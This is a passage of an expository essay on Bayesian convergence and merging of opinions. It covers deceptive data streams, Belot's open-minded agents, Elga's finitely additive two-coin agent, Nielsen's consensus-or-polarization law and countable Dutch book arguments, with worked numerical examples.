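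Huttegger admits that this construction can look like a way of hiding the failure set further, but answers that it follows from a plausible limit on what anyone can observe. He also acknowledges that which differences disappear depends on the prior, and that the construction magnifies disagreements between agents. R becomes the impossible event for the agent with the fair-coin prior but not for the agent with the mixed prior, even though neither could ever distinguish a member of R from a non-member by finite observation.

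He is right that no agent will live to see its probability fail to converge, but each change of mind happens after finitely many digits. The open-minded agent was 99 per cent sure of R after seven digits and less than 4 per cent sure after twelve. For finite data, it can be reassured that ten wide swings have a probability of at most 1 in 3.5 billion, but that number also comes from its own prior. Other replies to Belot change the theory. Elga gives up countable additivity, and Brian Weatherson replaces single probabilities with imprecise ones.

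### Which questions have this feature

Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, keeps the theory unchanged and asks how common the problem is. She sorts questions using a hierarchy based on the work of the mathematician René Baire. Level 0 contains quantities that finite data can determine to any precision. Level 1 includes hypotheses that finite data can verify if they are true or refute if they are false, and those for which some method of guessing always settles on the right answer after finitely many changes of mind. Belot's question belongs to level 2.

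| Hypothesis | Level | Where an agent with full support succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the first ten digits is a zero | 0 | On every stream |
| Every digit is a one | 1 | On a comeagre set |
| Exactly one digit is a one | 1 | On a comeagre set |
| The sequence is eventually periodic | 2 | On a meagre set if the agent is open-minded about it |

The proof for level 1 is short. If all streams that share enough opening digits with the actual one also have the same answer, or nearly the same, then the agent's estimate must approach the truth, because it is an average over those streams. Baire proved that, for level 1 questions, the streams without this property form a meagre set. Zaffora Blando also identifies a single comeagre set of streams that guarantees success on all the level 1 questions that a program can describe. Roughly, these are the streams that have every property that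 a program could confirm from finite data and that no opening segment of the stream rules out.

These results require full support. An agent that is certain the first digit will be a one cannot learn otherwise from streams that begin with a zero. Even with full support, success on a comeagre set does not protect an agent from a curator, who needs only one stream on which the agent fails. The agent with the flat prior, for example, fails on an endless run of ones.

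At every level from 2 upwards, Zaffora Blando finds questions on which failure is typical for any agent with full support and a prior that a program could calculate. Her example at level 2 is whether the stream is random by the agent's own standards. In Per Martin-Löf's sense, which she uses, a random stream passes every test that a program could run for patterns to which the prior gives probability zero. The agent gives probability 1 to the stream being random, and nothing it sees can lower that probability, even though the random streams form a meagre set.

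Unlike Belot's open-minded agent, which typically keeps changing its mind, this agent is typically certain of a falsehood from beginning to end. If a curator shows an agent with the fair-coin prior nothing but zeros, after a million of them it will still be certain that the complete sequence is random.

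## A sequence whose frequencies never settle

An agent can also stay certain of a falsehood forever about whether the proportion of ones in its data stream has a limit, which is a more ordinary question than randomness. The agent with the flat prior on a coin's bias is certain that it does. A curator can make this agent wrong by showing it one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last.

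Each run is longer than all the earlier runs combined, so it pulls the overall frequency of ones back across one half. At the end of every run of zeros, one third of the digits are ones. At the end of the runs of ones, the proportion is 5/7, then 21/31, then 85/127, and it approaches two thirds, so the overall frequency never settles.

### Why the agent expects a limit

The agent's prior is exchangeable, which means that the probability of a finite string depends only on how many ones and zeros it contains. The strings 110, 101 and 011, for example, each have probability 1/12. De Finetti proved that every countably additive exchangeable prior gives the same probabilities as picking a coin's bias at random and tossing that coin forever. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of ones settles with probability 1 whatever the bias, so it also settles with probability 1 under the prior.

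Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when nobody has chosen the order of the tosses. But an exchangeable agent learns nothing from the order of the digits, and this curator controls that order. After 15 digits, the agent has the same opinions it would have if the five ones and ten zeros had arrived thoroughly mixed.

| Digits seen | Proportion of ones | Probability that the frequency settles above one half | Probability that it settles |
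|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.714 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.333 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 31 | 0.677 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 63 | 0.333 | 0.004 | 1 |

The agent keeps revising its estimate of the limiting frequency, but it always believes that the frequency will settle. Its estimates also become more precise as the stream goes on. After 1,048,575 digits, it is about 97 per cent sure that the limit lies within 0.001 of one third, but by the end of the next run, the proportion of ones is two thirds.

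The digits are improbable under the agent's own predictions. After the first seven digits, it gives a probability of only 1 in 286 to the eight zeros that follow, and after 15 digits it gives about 1 in 29,500 to the next 16 ones. A statistician who saw this might doubt that order is irrelevant, but an agent that only conditions cannot, because its prior contains no alternative to exchangeability.

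### Certainty that no digits can change

Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Result 1. Suppose a prior gives positive probability to every finite string and probability 1 to a hypothesis H that is false on at least one stream. Then the failure set for H is not empty, and every stream in it is deceptive.

The proof takes one line. Since the streams on which H is false have probability zero, leaving them out does not change the probability of any string, so

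P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(H and x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1.

The agent therefore assigns H probability 1 at every stage of every stream, including streams where H is false.

This proof doesn't use countable additivity, so Result 1 also holds for priors that are only finitely additive. Gong and colleagues add that every prior that gives positive probability to all finite strings, countably additive or not, gives probability 1 to some hypothesis that is false on uncountably many streams, all of them deceptive. We can find one by classifying streams according to the lowest and highest levels that the frequency keeps returning to, which are 1/3 and 2/3 for the curator's sequence. If the frequency settles, the two levels are equal. There are uncountably many such pairs, and uncountably many streams belong to each. Only countably many pairs can have positive probability, so some pair has probability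 zero. The agent is certain that its stream does not belong to that pair, and any stream that does is deceptive.

A curator who knows which pairs the prior rules out can therefore always find a deceptive stream. This curator doesn't need to time its choices or know anything else about the agent's opinions, whereas the curator who kept an open-minded agent changing its mind had to watch for the agent's probability to cross one half.

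### Five grades of failure

Gong and colleagues divide the streams in a failure set into five grades. They ask whether the agent's probability comes arbitrarily close to the truth infinitely often, and whether it comes arbitrarily close to certainty in the falsehood infinitely often.

A simple agent can illustrate all five. It believes that the digits come from a coin whose bias is either 1/3 or 2/3, and starts with even odds. Each one doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each zero halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more ones than zeros the agent has seen. The hypothesis is that the frequency settles at 2/3, which is false on all of these streams:

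| Grade | What happens infinitely often | Example | Probability of the false hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close to the truth, not to the falsehood | 01 0011 000111 … | Moves between 1/2 and values ever closer to 0 |
| B | Close to neither | 01 01 01 … | Alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| C | Close to both | 10 0011 111000 00001111 … | Swings ever closer to both 0 and 1 |
| D | Close to the falsehood, not to the truth | 10 1100 111000 … | Moves between 1/2 and values ever closer to 1 |
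| E | Converges to the falsehood | 11010 11010 … | Tends to 1 |

In the first four examples, the frequency settles at 1/2. In the last, it settles at 3/5, and the odds for the false hypothesis double every five digits. After 50 digits, they are 1,024 to 1.

The grades run from least to most serious. Gong and colleagues put avoiding deception ahead of reaching the truth, so they treat C as more serious than B, even though an agent in grade C is nearly certain of the truth infinitely often and an agent in grade B never is. Someone who thinks it better to be right occasionally than never might reverse the two, though an agent in grade C can't tell which of its periods of near-certainty are correct.

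A sequence can have different grades for different hypotheses. For the agent with the flat prior, the curator's sequence has grade C on the hypothesis that the frequency settles above one half, because the probability in the first table swings back and forth, getting ever closer to 0 and 1. The sequence has grade E on the hypothesis that the frequency settles at all.

### Why the agent cannot tell

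According to Gong and colleagues, certainty in a falsehood is "introspectively indistinguishable" from certainty in a truth. The agent can examine only the digits and its own probabilities. It assigns probability 1 to the frequency settling, whether the digits come from the curator or an honest coin. The digits don't help either, because every finite opening of the curator's sequence is also the opening of streams whose frequency does settle.

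Gong and colleagues compare this with a remark by William James, who wrote in 1896 that no bell tolls to tell us when we have grasped the truth. James was describing an agent that may be right without knowing it. They consider deception worse, because the agent treats a false certainty exactly as it would treat a true one. If it faces a series of decisions that all depend on the same hypothesis, its certainty leads it, in the long run, to make every choice as it would if the hypothesis were true.

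Probability 1 is arguably weaker than certainty. Nielsen (2019) points out in *Essays on Learning and Induction* that an agent tossing a fair coin gives every infinite sequence probability zero, but would be wrong to rule out each one with certainty. The agent with the flat prior could likewise admit that a frequency without a limit is logically possible, but this would not change its behaviour. An agent that maximises expected value gives no weight to an event of probability zero, so it would stake any finite sum against a penny on the frequency having a limit.

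### An agent that has thought of the sequence

A second agent suspects this particular curator. It gives probability 0.1 to the exact sequence above and 0.9 to the first agent's uniform mixture of coins. The first seven digits are 1001111. The curator's sequence predicts them with probability 1, whereas the mixture gives them probability

5! × 2! / 8! = 240 / 40,320 = 1/168.

The second agent's probability for the sequence is then

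0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/168) ≈ 0.949.

It rises from 0.57 after three digits to 0.9998 after 15. The second agent now gives almost no probability to the frequency settling, while the first agent still gives it probability 1.

The initial suspicion could have been much smaller. The mixture assigns the first 31 digits a probability of about 1 in 1.4 billion, so an agent that initially gave the sequence a probability of one in a million would give it more than 99.9 per cent after seeing those digits.

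However, this protection is very narrow. If the curator swaps the ones and zeros, the first digit rules out the suspected sequence and leaves the second agent with exactly the first agent's opinions. From then on, the second agent is certain that the frequency will settle, although it never does. Result 1 implies that such streams must exist, because the second agent also gives positive probability to every finite string.

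Nielsen proves that an agent's opinions as a whole settle down on a given stream exactly when the prior probabilities of the strings it learns stay above some positive number. This holds for every stream, not just with probability 1. On the curator's sequence, the second agent's prior probabilities for these strings never fall below 0.1, and its opinions settle on the truth. The first agent's fall towards zero on every stream, so its opinions as a whole never settle, even if its probabilities for particular hypotheses do.

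Nielsen considers whether rationality could require the probability of everything possible to stay above some fixed positive limit, and expects many people to find this unacceptable. No prior over infinite streams can meet the requirement. The probabilities of the 2ⁿ strings of length n must add up to 1, so when n is large enough, at least one of them falls below the limit.

### When agents expect to agree

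The two agents see the same digits and began with fairly similar opinions. Bayesians often say that shared evidence will remove such differences as remain. They usually cite Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, which Cisewski and colleagues applied to agents who agree on which events have probability zero. The theorem also works in one direction at a time, under a weaker condition called absolute continuity.

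A prior P is absolutely continuous with respect to a prior Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The total variation distance between two agents' beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, an agent with prior P is certain that this distance will shrink to zero as both agents condition on the same digits. QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, explains that the agreement covers the entire future path, not just the next digit.

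The condition can hold in only one direction, as it does here. The second agent's prior gives 90 per cent of its weight to the first agent's prior, so the first agent rules out everything the second does. The first agent is therefore certain that they will come to agree. The second agent has no such assurance, because it gives probability 0.1 to a sequence to which the first agent gives probability zero.

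The second agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the digits departing from the suspected sequence at some point. If they do, it rules out the sequence and agrees completely with the first agent from then on. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the digits following the sequence forever. In that case, the distance between the agents equals the second agent's probability for the sequence, so it grows from 0.1 at the start to 0.949 after seven digits and tends to 1, the greatest possible disagreement.

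On the curator's sequence, the first agent sees the second agent's opinions move steadily away from its own, although it was certain this would not happen. If the first agent knows the second agent's prior, it can't learn anything from this, because the second agent's opinions follow entirely from that prior and digits the first agent has already seen.

### Consensus or polarization

In a chapter written with Rush Stewart, Nielsen proves that the second agent's two possibilities are the only ones any such agent can expect. For any priors P and Q, a standard theorem of measure theory splits P into two parts:

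P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ.

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ gives probability 1 to an event with probability 0 under Q. For the second agent, Pᵃ is the mixture of coins, Pˢ gives probability 1 to the curator's sequence, and δ is 0.9. Under what Nielsen calls the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law, an agent with prior P gives probability δ to the distance shrinking to 0 and probability 1 − δ to it growing to 1. So the agent cannot coherently give positive probability to the distance tending to 0.6 or oscillating for ever.

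The law assumes that both agents see the same growing evidence, that this evidence eventually settles every event in question, and that Q gives positive probability to any finite evidence that has positive probability under P. The proof treats P as if a coin of bias δ had chosen between its two parts, Pᵃ and Pˢ. If the coin chose Pᵃ, the agents come to agree, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. If it chose Pˢ, some event has probability 1 under Pˢ and zero under Q, and conditioning on the evidence changes neither value. By the same theorem, P's posterior approaches that of Pˢ, so its distance from Q's posterior tends to 1.

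It also follows that an agent can be certain of agreement only if absolute continuity holds. Nielsen thinks this greatly weakens the claim that rational agents can resolve their differences by sharing evidence, because Bayesian theory does not require their priors to be related in this way.

The probabilities δ and 1 − δ are the agent's own, so the law doesn't limit what a curator can show. The agent with the flat prior and a third agent, whose prior density for the coin's bias θ is 2θ, agree on which events have probability zero, so each gives probability one to their opinions merging. But their opinions don't merge if the curator shows only zeros. After a million zeros, the first agent gives a probability of about 0.63 to the long-run frequency of ones being below one in a million, and the third gives it about 0.26. As more zeros arrive, the distance between their opinions tends to 1/e,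 or about 0.37.

On the curator's sequence of doubling runs, these same two agents do come to agree more and more closely about where the frequency will settle, because both ones and zeros keep arriving and outweigh the difference between their priors. Both remain certain that the frequency will settle, though it never does. A community of agents with different smooth priors on a coin's bias would reach the same false consensus.

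### Whether agents should agree on what is impossible

The philosopher John Earman considered whether agreement about which hypotheses have probability zero partly defines a scientific community. Nielsen replies that such a definition would not be evidence that actual researchers agree to that extent. He also considers using absolute continuity to separate radical disagreement from the ordinary kind, but finds that it classifies some cases oddly. Absolute continuity fails if one agent gives an event probability zero and another gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give it 0.01 and 0.99. The distinction can still matter a great deal, since the second agent's suspicion of one in a million was enough to separate it almost completely from the first agent within 31 digits.

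Agents can also move apart when they agree about what is impossible. Nielsen gives an example in which two agents think a coin is fair but give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to an unrelated event G. Let A be the hypothesis that either the coin lands heads and G occurs, or it lands tails and G does not. Both agents give A a probability of 1/2. When they see the coin land heads, A becomes equivalent to G, so their probabilities for A change to 0.1 and 0.9. If the coin had landed tails, the probabilities would have changed to 0.9 and 0.1.

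Evidence polarizes two agents about a hypothesis in this way when it lowers one agent's probability for the hypothesis and raises the other's. Their opinions as a whole may still become more similar. In another of Nielsen's examples, two polling experts learn who won the primaries. One expert's probability that a particular party will win the election falls from 11/24 to 1/3, and the other's rises from 7/12 to 2/3, while the total variation distance between their full probability distributions falls from 5/8 to 1/3.

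If two agents give probability zero to the same events, and further evidence eventually determines the answer, both are certain that the gap between their beliefs will close. But the evidence may never determine the answer. Danenberg (2025) found that when Bayesian agents receive the same public information about something with several dimensions, their beliefs about every dimension can diverge even after infinitely many signals. This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which guarantees agreement only about what the shared evidence eventually determines.

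## A finitely additive agent that expects to be misled

Every countably additive agent is certain that it will converge to the truth about any identifiable hypothesis, even if a curator writes the digits. But Elga describes an agent without countable additivity that, before it sees any data, gives probability 1 to becoming sure of a falsehood.

This agent believes that two coins will produce the digits, one after the other. One coin gives 90 per cent ones and the other gives 10 per cent. Under the ones-first hypothesis, the 90 per cent coin produces an opening stretch and the 10 per cent coin produces the rest. The zeros-first hypothesis reverses the order. The agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. It is sure that the opening stretch will end, but it treats the length like the winning number in the fair infinite lottery, so for any given number, it is certain that the stretch is longer.

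Let H be the hypothesis that the limiting frequency of ones is 0.9. A finite opening stretch does not affect a limiting frequency, so H is true under zeros-first and false under ones-first. Its prior probability is therefore 1/2.

### Building the prior

It isn't obvious that any coherent prior can combine these opinions. To construct the ones-first half, let Pₙ be the prior of an agent that is sure the 90 per cent coin produces the first n digits and the 10 per cent coin produces the rest. Each Pₙ is an ordinary countably additive prior. The probability of any particular opening string of m digits stops changing once n reaches m, because the 90 per cent coin then produces the whole string. The probability that the limiting frequency is 0.1 equals 1 for every n. So we would like to define the agent's probability for each event as the limit of its probability under Pₙ as n grows.

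For some events there is no limit. If the agent also has opinions about the length of the opening stretch, the probability that this length is even runs 0, 1, 0, 1, … as n increases. Elga solves this with a Banach limit, a rule LIM that assigns a number to every bounded sequence and has four properties:

1. It equals the ordinary limit if there is one.
2. The LIM of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their LIMs, and multiplying a sequence by a constant multiplies its LIM by the same constant.
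3. If no term of a sequence is negative, its LIM is not negative.
4. Dropping the first term of a sequence leaves its LIM unchanged.

Dropping the first term of 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the two sequences add up to 1, 1, 1, …. They have the same LIM, and their LIMs add up to 1, so each must be 1/2.

The ones-first half of the prior is P(A) = LIM Pₙ(A) for every event A, and the zeros-first half is the same with the coins swapped. Property 2 makes the result finitely additive. It is not countably additive, because each possible length of the opening stretch has probability zero, even though the stretch is certain to have one of those lengths. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that Banach limits exist, and nobody can write one down explicitly. This hardly matters for H, because the probabilities relevant to H are ordinary limits.

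### What the agent learns from ten digits

Suppose that nine of the first ten digits are ones. The odds in favour of ones-first are

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸ = 43,046,721.

Ones-first implies that H is false. After seeing 90 per cent ones, the agent gives odds of 43 million to 1 against a limiting frequency of 90 per cent.

After k ones and z zeros, the odds against H are 9ᵏ⁻ᶻ. If the limiting frequency is 0.9, the ones lead by about 0.8n after n digits, so the agent's probability for H tends to 0 although H is true. If the limiting frequency is 0.1, the zeros lead by the same margin and the probability tends to 1 although H is false. Every stream with either of these limits is deceptive, and the agent gives these streams a combined prior probability of 1.

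An honest coin that gives 90 per cent ones is enough to cause this, even if no curator intervenes. The agent converges to the truth about H only on streams that it has ruled out. For example, if a curator repeats 110 forever, the limiting frequency of ones is 2/3, so H is false, and the agent's odds against H grow ninefold every three digits.

The agent is also open-minded about H. Its probability for H is at least one half when the string has at least as many zeros as ones, and below one half otherwise. So after any string, enough consecutive zeros will bring the probability to at least one half, and enough consecutive ones will bring it below one half. For example, after nine ones and one zero, eight more zeros bring it to one half.

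Belot's argument about open-minded agents doesn't use countable additivity, so the streams on which this agent changes its mind forever form a comeagre set here too. But the agent expects to be misled on other streams. If the limiting frequency is 0.9 or 0.1, the ones or the zeros eventually take the lead for good, and the agent stops changing its mind. It therefore gives probability zero to changing its mind forever, just as a countably additive agent does. Cisewski and colleagues make a related point. The agent is certain that the frequency of ones will settle, which happens only on a meagre set of streams, so it breaks one of the two conditions for modesty that they attribute to Belot.

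### Right at every stage and wrong in the limit

An agent that knows it will end up wrong about H cannot fix this by believing the opposite, because there is no stage at which it expects to be wrong.

The agent is certain that the opening stretch is longer than ten digits, so if ones-first is true, the first ten digits all come from the 90 per cent coin. With probability 0.987, at least seven of them are ones. The odds are then at least 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 against H, which is indeed false. The same calculation works for zeros-first with the digits swapped. So before seeing any digits, the agent gives probability 0.987 to its posterior being within 0.01 of the truth after ten. It gives a probability of less than 1 in 10²² to a larger error after 100 digits.

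Mathematicians call this convergence in probability. For every tolerance ε,

P{ x : |P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) − I_H(x)| > ε } → 0 as n → ∞.

By the convergence theorem, a countably additive agent's posterior converges to the truth almost surely, meaning that the set of streams on which it tends to the truth has probability 1. For such an agent, almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, so the posterior converges in both senses. This finitely additive agent's posterior for H converges in probability, but the set of streams on which it tends to the truth has probability 0.

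Let Vₘ be the set of streams on which the agent fails to favour the truth about H at digit m and at every later digit. The probability that the agent fails at digit n shrinks to zero as n grows, so Vₘ has probability zero for every m. But each stream with a limiting frequency of 0.9 or 0.1 belongs to some Vₘ, so the union of these sets has probability 1. The agent is therefore certain that it will start failing permanently at some digit, but for any digit we name, it is certain that this won't have happened yet.

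Suppose ones-first is true and the opening stretch lasts 1,000 digits. After those digits, the agent has seen about 900 ones and 100 zeros, and is rightly almost certain that H is false. Zeros then arrive nine times as often as ones. The counts are equal around digit 2,000, and from then on the agent becomes ever more certain of H. A plan to reverse its opinion at digit 2,000 would have prevented this error. But the agent would have rejected that plan at the start, because it was certain that the opening stretch would last much longer than 2,000 digits. It would have rejected a plan to reverse at any other digit for the same reason.

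### Whether this is humility

Elga calls an agent epistemically humble if it is less than certain that its opinions will converge to the truth. Cisewski and colleagues deny that the finitely additive agent is humble. They argue that at each stage it is practically certain that its posterior will converge to the right answer. They say Elga gets the opposite result only by considering histories that run past the change of coin, and at every finite stage the agent gives probability zero to having seen such a history.

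By the usual definitions, Elga is right. The agent conditions only on strings of digits, each of which has positive probability, and the set of streams on which its posterior for H converges to the truth has probability zero. Cisewski and colleagues argue for almost sure convergence one finite stage at a time, which establishes only convergence in probability. They acknowledge that the union of the null events they set aside at each stage is certain to happen.

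Their objection is stronger as a comment on the agent's behaviour. After nine ones in ten digits, the agent would risk 43 million dollars to win one dollar if H is false. The agent is certain that it will be misled, but it never acts on that certainty because it always expects to be misled later.

A less extreme version of the agent does act on its doubts. Suppose it gives a prior probability of 99 per cent to a single coin being used throughout, equally likely to be the 90 per cent or the 10 per cent coin, and 1 per cent to the two-coin story. If most of the digits are ones, its probability for H rises to about 0.99 and stays there, however many digits arrive. Its doubt remains at the level it chose in advance, much like that of the agent that gave a 1 per cent probability to a curator imitating an honest coin.

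Cisewski and colleagues also object that the agent can't learn at what point the coins change. Whatever it has seen, it is certain that the change is still to come. If a thousand digits are mostly ones and the next million are mostly zeros, it concludes that the 10 per cent coin has been in use all along and that the early run of ones was an extremely unlikely coincidence.

We can turn this into a question about the digits themselves by asking whether the last tie between ones and zeros comes after a multiple of four digits. Every stream the agent takes seriously has a last tie, which must come after an even number of digits. If the opening stretch lasts n digits, the last tie comes somewhere around digit 2n. For large n, this position is almost equally likely to be a multiple of four or not, whatever the first few digits were. In the limit, the probability is exactly 1/2 after any finite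 string, so the agent's probability never moves, even though the complete stream determines the answer.

### An agent that knows it will learn nothing

With one change to the prior, the agent is never misled about H but is still unable to learn about it. Cisewski and colleagues let a fair coin produce the opening stretch in both halves, and keep the 10 per cent coin for the rest of the stream in one half and the 90 per cent coin in the other. The two halves then differ only about the limit. Every string of n digits has probability 2⁻ⁿ under both, so the probability of H is 1/2 after every string. The agent is certain that it will remain undecided for ever, and its posterior does not converge to the truth even in probability.

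Cisewski and colleagues agree that this is a real failure of convergence, but they consider the prior unreasonable for two reasons. The agent knows in advance that no data will ever make it certain. It also can't reach agreement with countably additive agents who share its view of which finite strings are impossible, even though those agents come to agree with one another.

The complaint about certainty is weaker than the complaint about agreement, because an agent can be right to expect no answer. The agent facing an imitating curator was right to expect none, but nothing in its data could have answered its question, while here the complete stream does settle H. The only reason the agent with the fair opening coin cannot learn the answer is that it is certain every informative digit lies beyond any point it will reach.

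### When finitely additive agents converge

Nielsen proves that a finitely additive prior that gives positive probability to every finite string converges to the truth in probability for every hypothesis if and only if it has what he calls the approximation property. A prior has this property if, for every hypothesis A and every margin ε > 0, there is a hypothesis C that can be decided from finitely many digits, such that A and C disagree with probability less than ε.

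One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the posterior for A converges in probability. Choose a large n and let C be the hypothesis that the posterior for A is at least one half after n digits. The first n digits determine whether C is true. Wherever A and C disagree, the posterior after n digits is wrong by at least one half, and this has a small probability because n is large.

For the other direction, suppose that A and C disagree with probability η. Once the digits determine whether C is true, the posterior for A differs from C's truth value by at most the posterior probability that A and C disagree. That posterior probability averages η over all strings of length n, so it exceeds ε with probability at most η/ε. We can make this bound as small as we like by choosing C so that η is small enough.

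The usual proof of almost sure convergence also starts from such stand-ins, but it then groups streams by the time at which a posterior first crosses a threshold, and there are infinitely many possible times. The argument here only sums over the 2ⁿ strings of a fixed length n, so finite additivity is enough.

The argument deals with one hypothesis at a time, so it applies to the agent with two coins. H has good finite stand-ins, though they look like its opposite. For example, "at least five of the first ten digits are zeros" disagrees with "the limiting frequency of ones is 0.9" with probability about 0.0009. But no finite stand-in agrees with the hypothesis about the last tie with probability above one half. The prior therefore lacks the approximation property, even though the agent's posterior for H converges in probability.

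Nielsen combines his theorem with a 2014 result by Pomatto and others to show that an agent's prior has this property if and only if the agent's opinions merge, in probability, with those of every agent whose prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the first agent's. An agent without the property therefore fails to reach agreement with at least one such agent.

### An agent deceived by a single one

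Even an agent that converges in probability on every hypothesis can expect to be deceived, as Nielsen shows with another example. Let D be the hypothesis that exactly one digit in the stream is a one. Suppose the agent gives half its prior to tosses of a fair coin and half to D. Within the half on D, each particular position for the one has probability zero. (To secure the approximation property, this half must also give every set of positions a probability of either 0 or 1.)

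If the stream opens with ten zeros, the agent's probability for D rises from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025. If a one then appears and every later digit is a zero, D is true. But the agent had given probability zero to a one at that position if D was true, so its probability for D drops to zero and stays there. The same thing happens on every stream in D, so the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to ending up certain of a falsehood about D.

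A curator could cause this by showing a single well-placed digit, as late as it liked. The fair-coin agent would also fail on these streams, but it assigns them probability zero.

### The missing condition

Nielsen identifies what must be added to rule out such failures. He works with almost uniform convergence, which is convergence at a common pace outside a set of arbitrarily small probability. Khan and colleagues' agent lacked this kind of convergence. With countable additivity, almost uniform convergence is equivalent to almost sure convergence. With finite additivity alone, it implies both almost sure convergence and convergence in probability, but neither of those implies it.

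When probability is only finitely additive, almost sure convergence doesn't imply convergence in probability. In the fair lottery over all whole numbers, let fₙ be 1 if the winning number is greater than n and 0 otherwise. Whatever number wins, fₙ eventually falls to 0 and stays there. But at each n, the agent is certain that fₙ is still 1. The agent with two coins was in the reverse situation, almost certain of being right at each stage but certain of being wrong in the end.

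Nielsen proves that a prior converges to the truth almost uniformly if and only if it has the approximation property and is countably additive on what he calls conditional hitting times. The second condition means that, for any hypothesis and any threshold, the probability that the posterior ever exceeds the threshold equals the sum, over all n ≥ 1, of the probabilities that it first does so at digit n.

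The agent with two coins breaks this rule for H. Its probability for H exceeds 0.99 once the zeros lead by three, which makes the odds 729 to 1. If zeros-first is true, this is sure to happen during the opening stretch. If ones-first is true, the probability that it happens by any fixed digit never exceeds (1/9)³, or 1/729, however late the digit. The probabilities for all the separate digits therefore add up to

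½ × 1 + ½ × 1/729 ≈ 0.501.

But the agent gives probability 1 to the event that its posterior for H will exceed 0.99 at some time, because under ones-first the zeros must eventually take over. The difference is the prior probability of 1/2 that it gives to cases where it wrongly becomes sure of H.

This also breaks the limit on confident mistakes that protected the judge from the prosecutor. An agent that starts with probability 1/2 for H should have a chance of at most 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, of ever becoming more than 99 per cent sure of it. The agent with two coins stays within this limit up to any fixed digit but exceeds it over the whole stream.

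Neither condition implies the other, and together they are sufficient for almost sure convergence. Nielsen leaves open which conditions are both necessary and sufficient. He proves that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors satisfy both conditions, so giving up countable additivity does not by itself make an agent humble.

Such a prior can still be very strange. His construction starts with the fair-coin prior and changes only the probabilities of complicated sets of streams. One resulting agent forecasts every digit as if it came from a fair coin, but gives probability 1 to the stream being eventually periodic. No data can change that opinion, and the agent is certain that its opinions will converge to the truth.

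### Forecasts that determine the limit

In 1965, Lester Dubins and Savage proposed another way to construct finitely additive priors. The agent gives a probability for the first observation and, for every possible history, a probability for the next one. This list of forecasts is called a strategy, and the prior it generates is called a strategic measure. Armstrong and Sudderth set out the definition for a pair of observations in *Nearly Strategic Measures* (1981).

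Purves and Sudderth (1976), in *Some Finitely Additive Probability*, extended these measures to all Borel sets by squeezing each one between an open set and a closed set. They could then carry over many of the classical limit theorems. If the forecasts are countably additive, their extension agrees with the usual one. A forecast for a single binary digit has only two outcomes, so it can't violate countable additivity. For streams of zeros and ones, strategies therefore produce only countably additive priors, and the agent with two coins can't have obtained its opinion of H from its forecasts. (When a single observation can take infinitely many values, finitely additive priors can cause trouble at once, through failures of conglomerability, which belong to the next case.)

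Suppose an ordinary agent believes that a single coin produces the whole stream and gives even odds to its being the 90 per cent or the 10 per cent coin. This agent assigns each finite string the same probability as the finitely additive agent does, so no finite record can favour one agent over the other. After nine ones in ten digits, both expect another one with probability almost exactly 0.9. But the ordinary agent gives odds of 43 million to 1 in favour of H, and the finitely additive agent gives the same odds against it.

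### Whether infinitely many bets can settle the matter

The agent with two coins meets de Finetti's standard of coherence, which protects only against sure losses from finitely many bets. The best-known argument for a stricter standard is the countable Dutch book, an infinite series of seemingly fair bets that together guarantee a loss, like the one against the fair lottery. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe that works against every merely finitely additive prior. It starts with mutually exclusive events whose union has a greater probability than the sum of their probabilities. The agent buys a bet on the union, sells a bet on each event, and loses the difference in price whatever happens.

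For the agent with two coins, we can construct a sure loss using the last tie between ones and zeros. The agent gives probability 1 to there being a last tie and probability 0 to its coming at any particular digit. It will therefore pay a dollar for a ticket that returns a dollar if there is a last tie. It will also give away a separate ticket for each possible digit that pays a dollar if the last tie comes there. The agent loses the dollar it spent whether or not there is a last tie, because if it collects a dollar on the first ticket, it must pay a dollar on one of the tickets it gave away.

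Vann McGee replied in 1999 that countably additive agents can suffer the same fate. His bets concern a fair coin, and in particular the toss on which it first lands tails:

| Bet | Loses | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 if the first toss is heads | £3 if the first toss is tails |
| 2 | £4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | £12 if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | £12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | £32 if it is on toss 3 |
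| 4 | £32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | £80 if it is on toss 4 |

The series continues this way, and every bet has an expected value of £1. Yet the agent always loses £1 in total. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 2, it loses £1 on the first bet, wins £12 on the second and loses £12 on the third. Richard Pettigrew concluded in 2020 that being vulnerable to a sure loss from countably many bets is not a sign of irrationality, since even an agent that correctly believes a coin is fair cannot avoid it.

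Lopez-Wild thinks this dismissal is too quick, because McGee's stakes grow without limit. He cites 2003 lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman, who allows an infinite series of bets only if the running total always approaches a limit and stays within a fixed bound. Under that rule, only an agent with a countably additive prior can avoid a Dutch book. The bets on the last tie satisfy the rule, since their running total is always either zero or a loss of one dollar.

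Lopez-Wild then proposes a broader class, mean-convergent bets, in which the expected value of the first n bets must approach the expected value of the whole series. He argues that agents face a Dutch book of this kind if and only if they are not countably additive. But the bets on the last tie are not mean-convergent under the agent's own expectations, because the agent values every finite part of the series at zero, while the whole series is a certain loss of a dollar.

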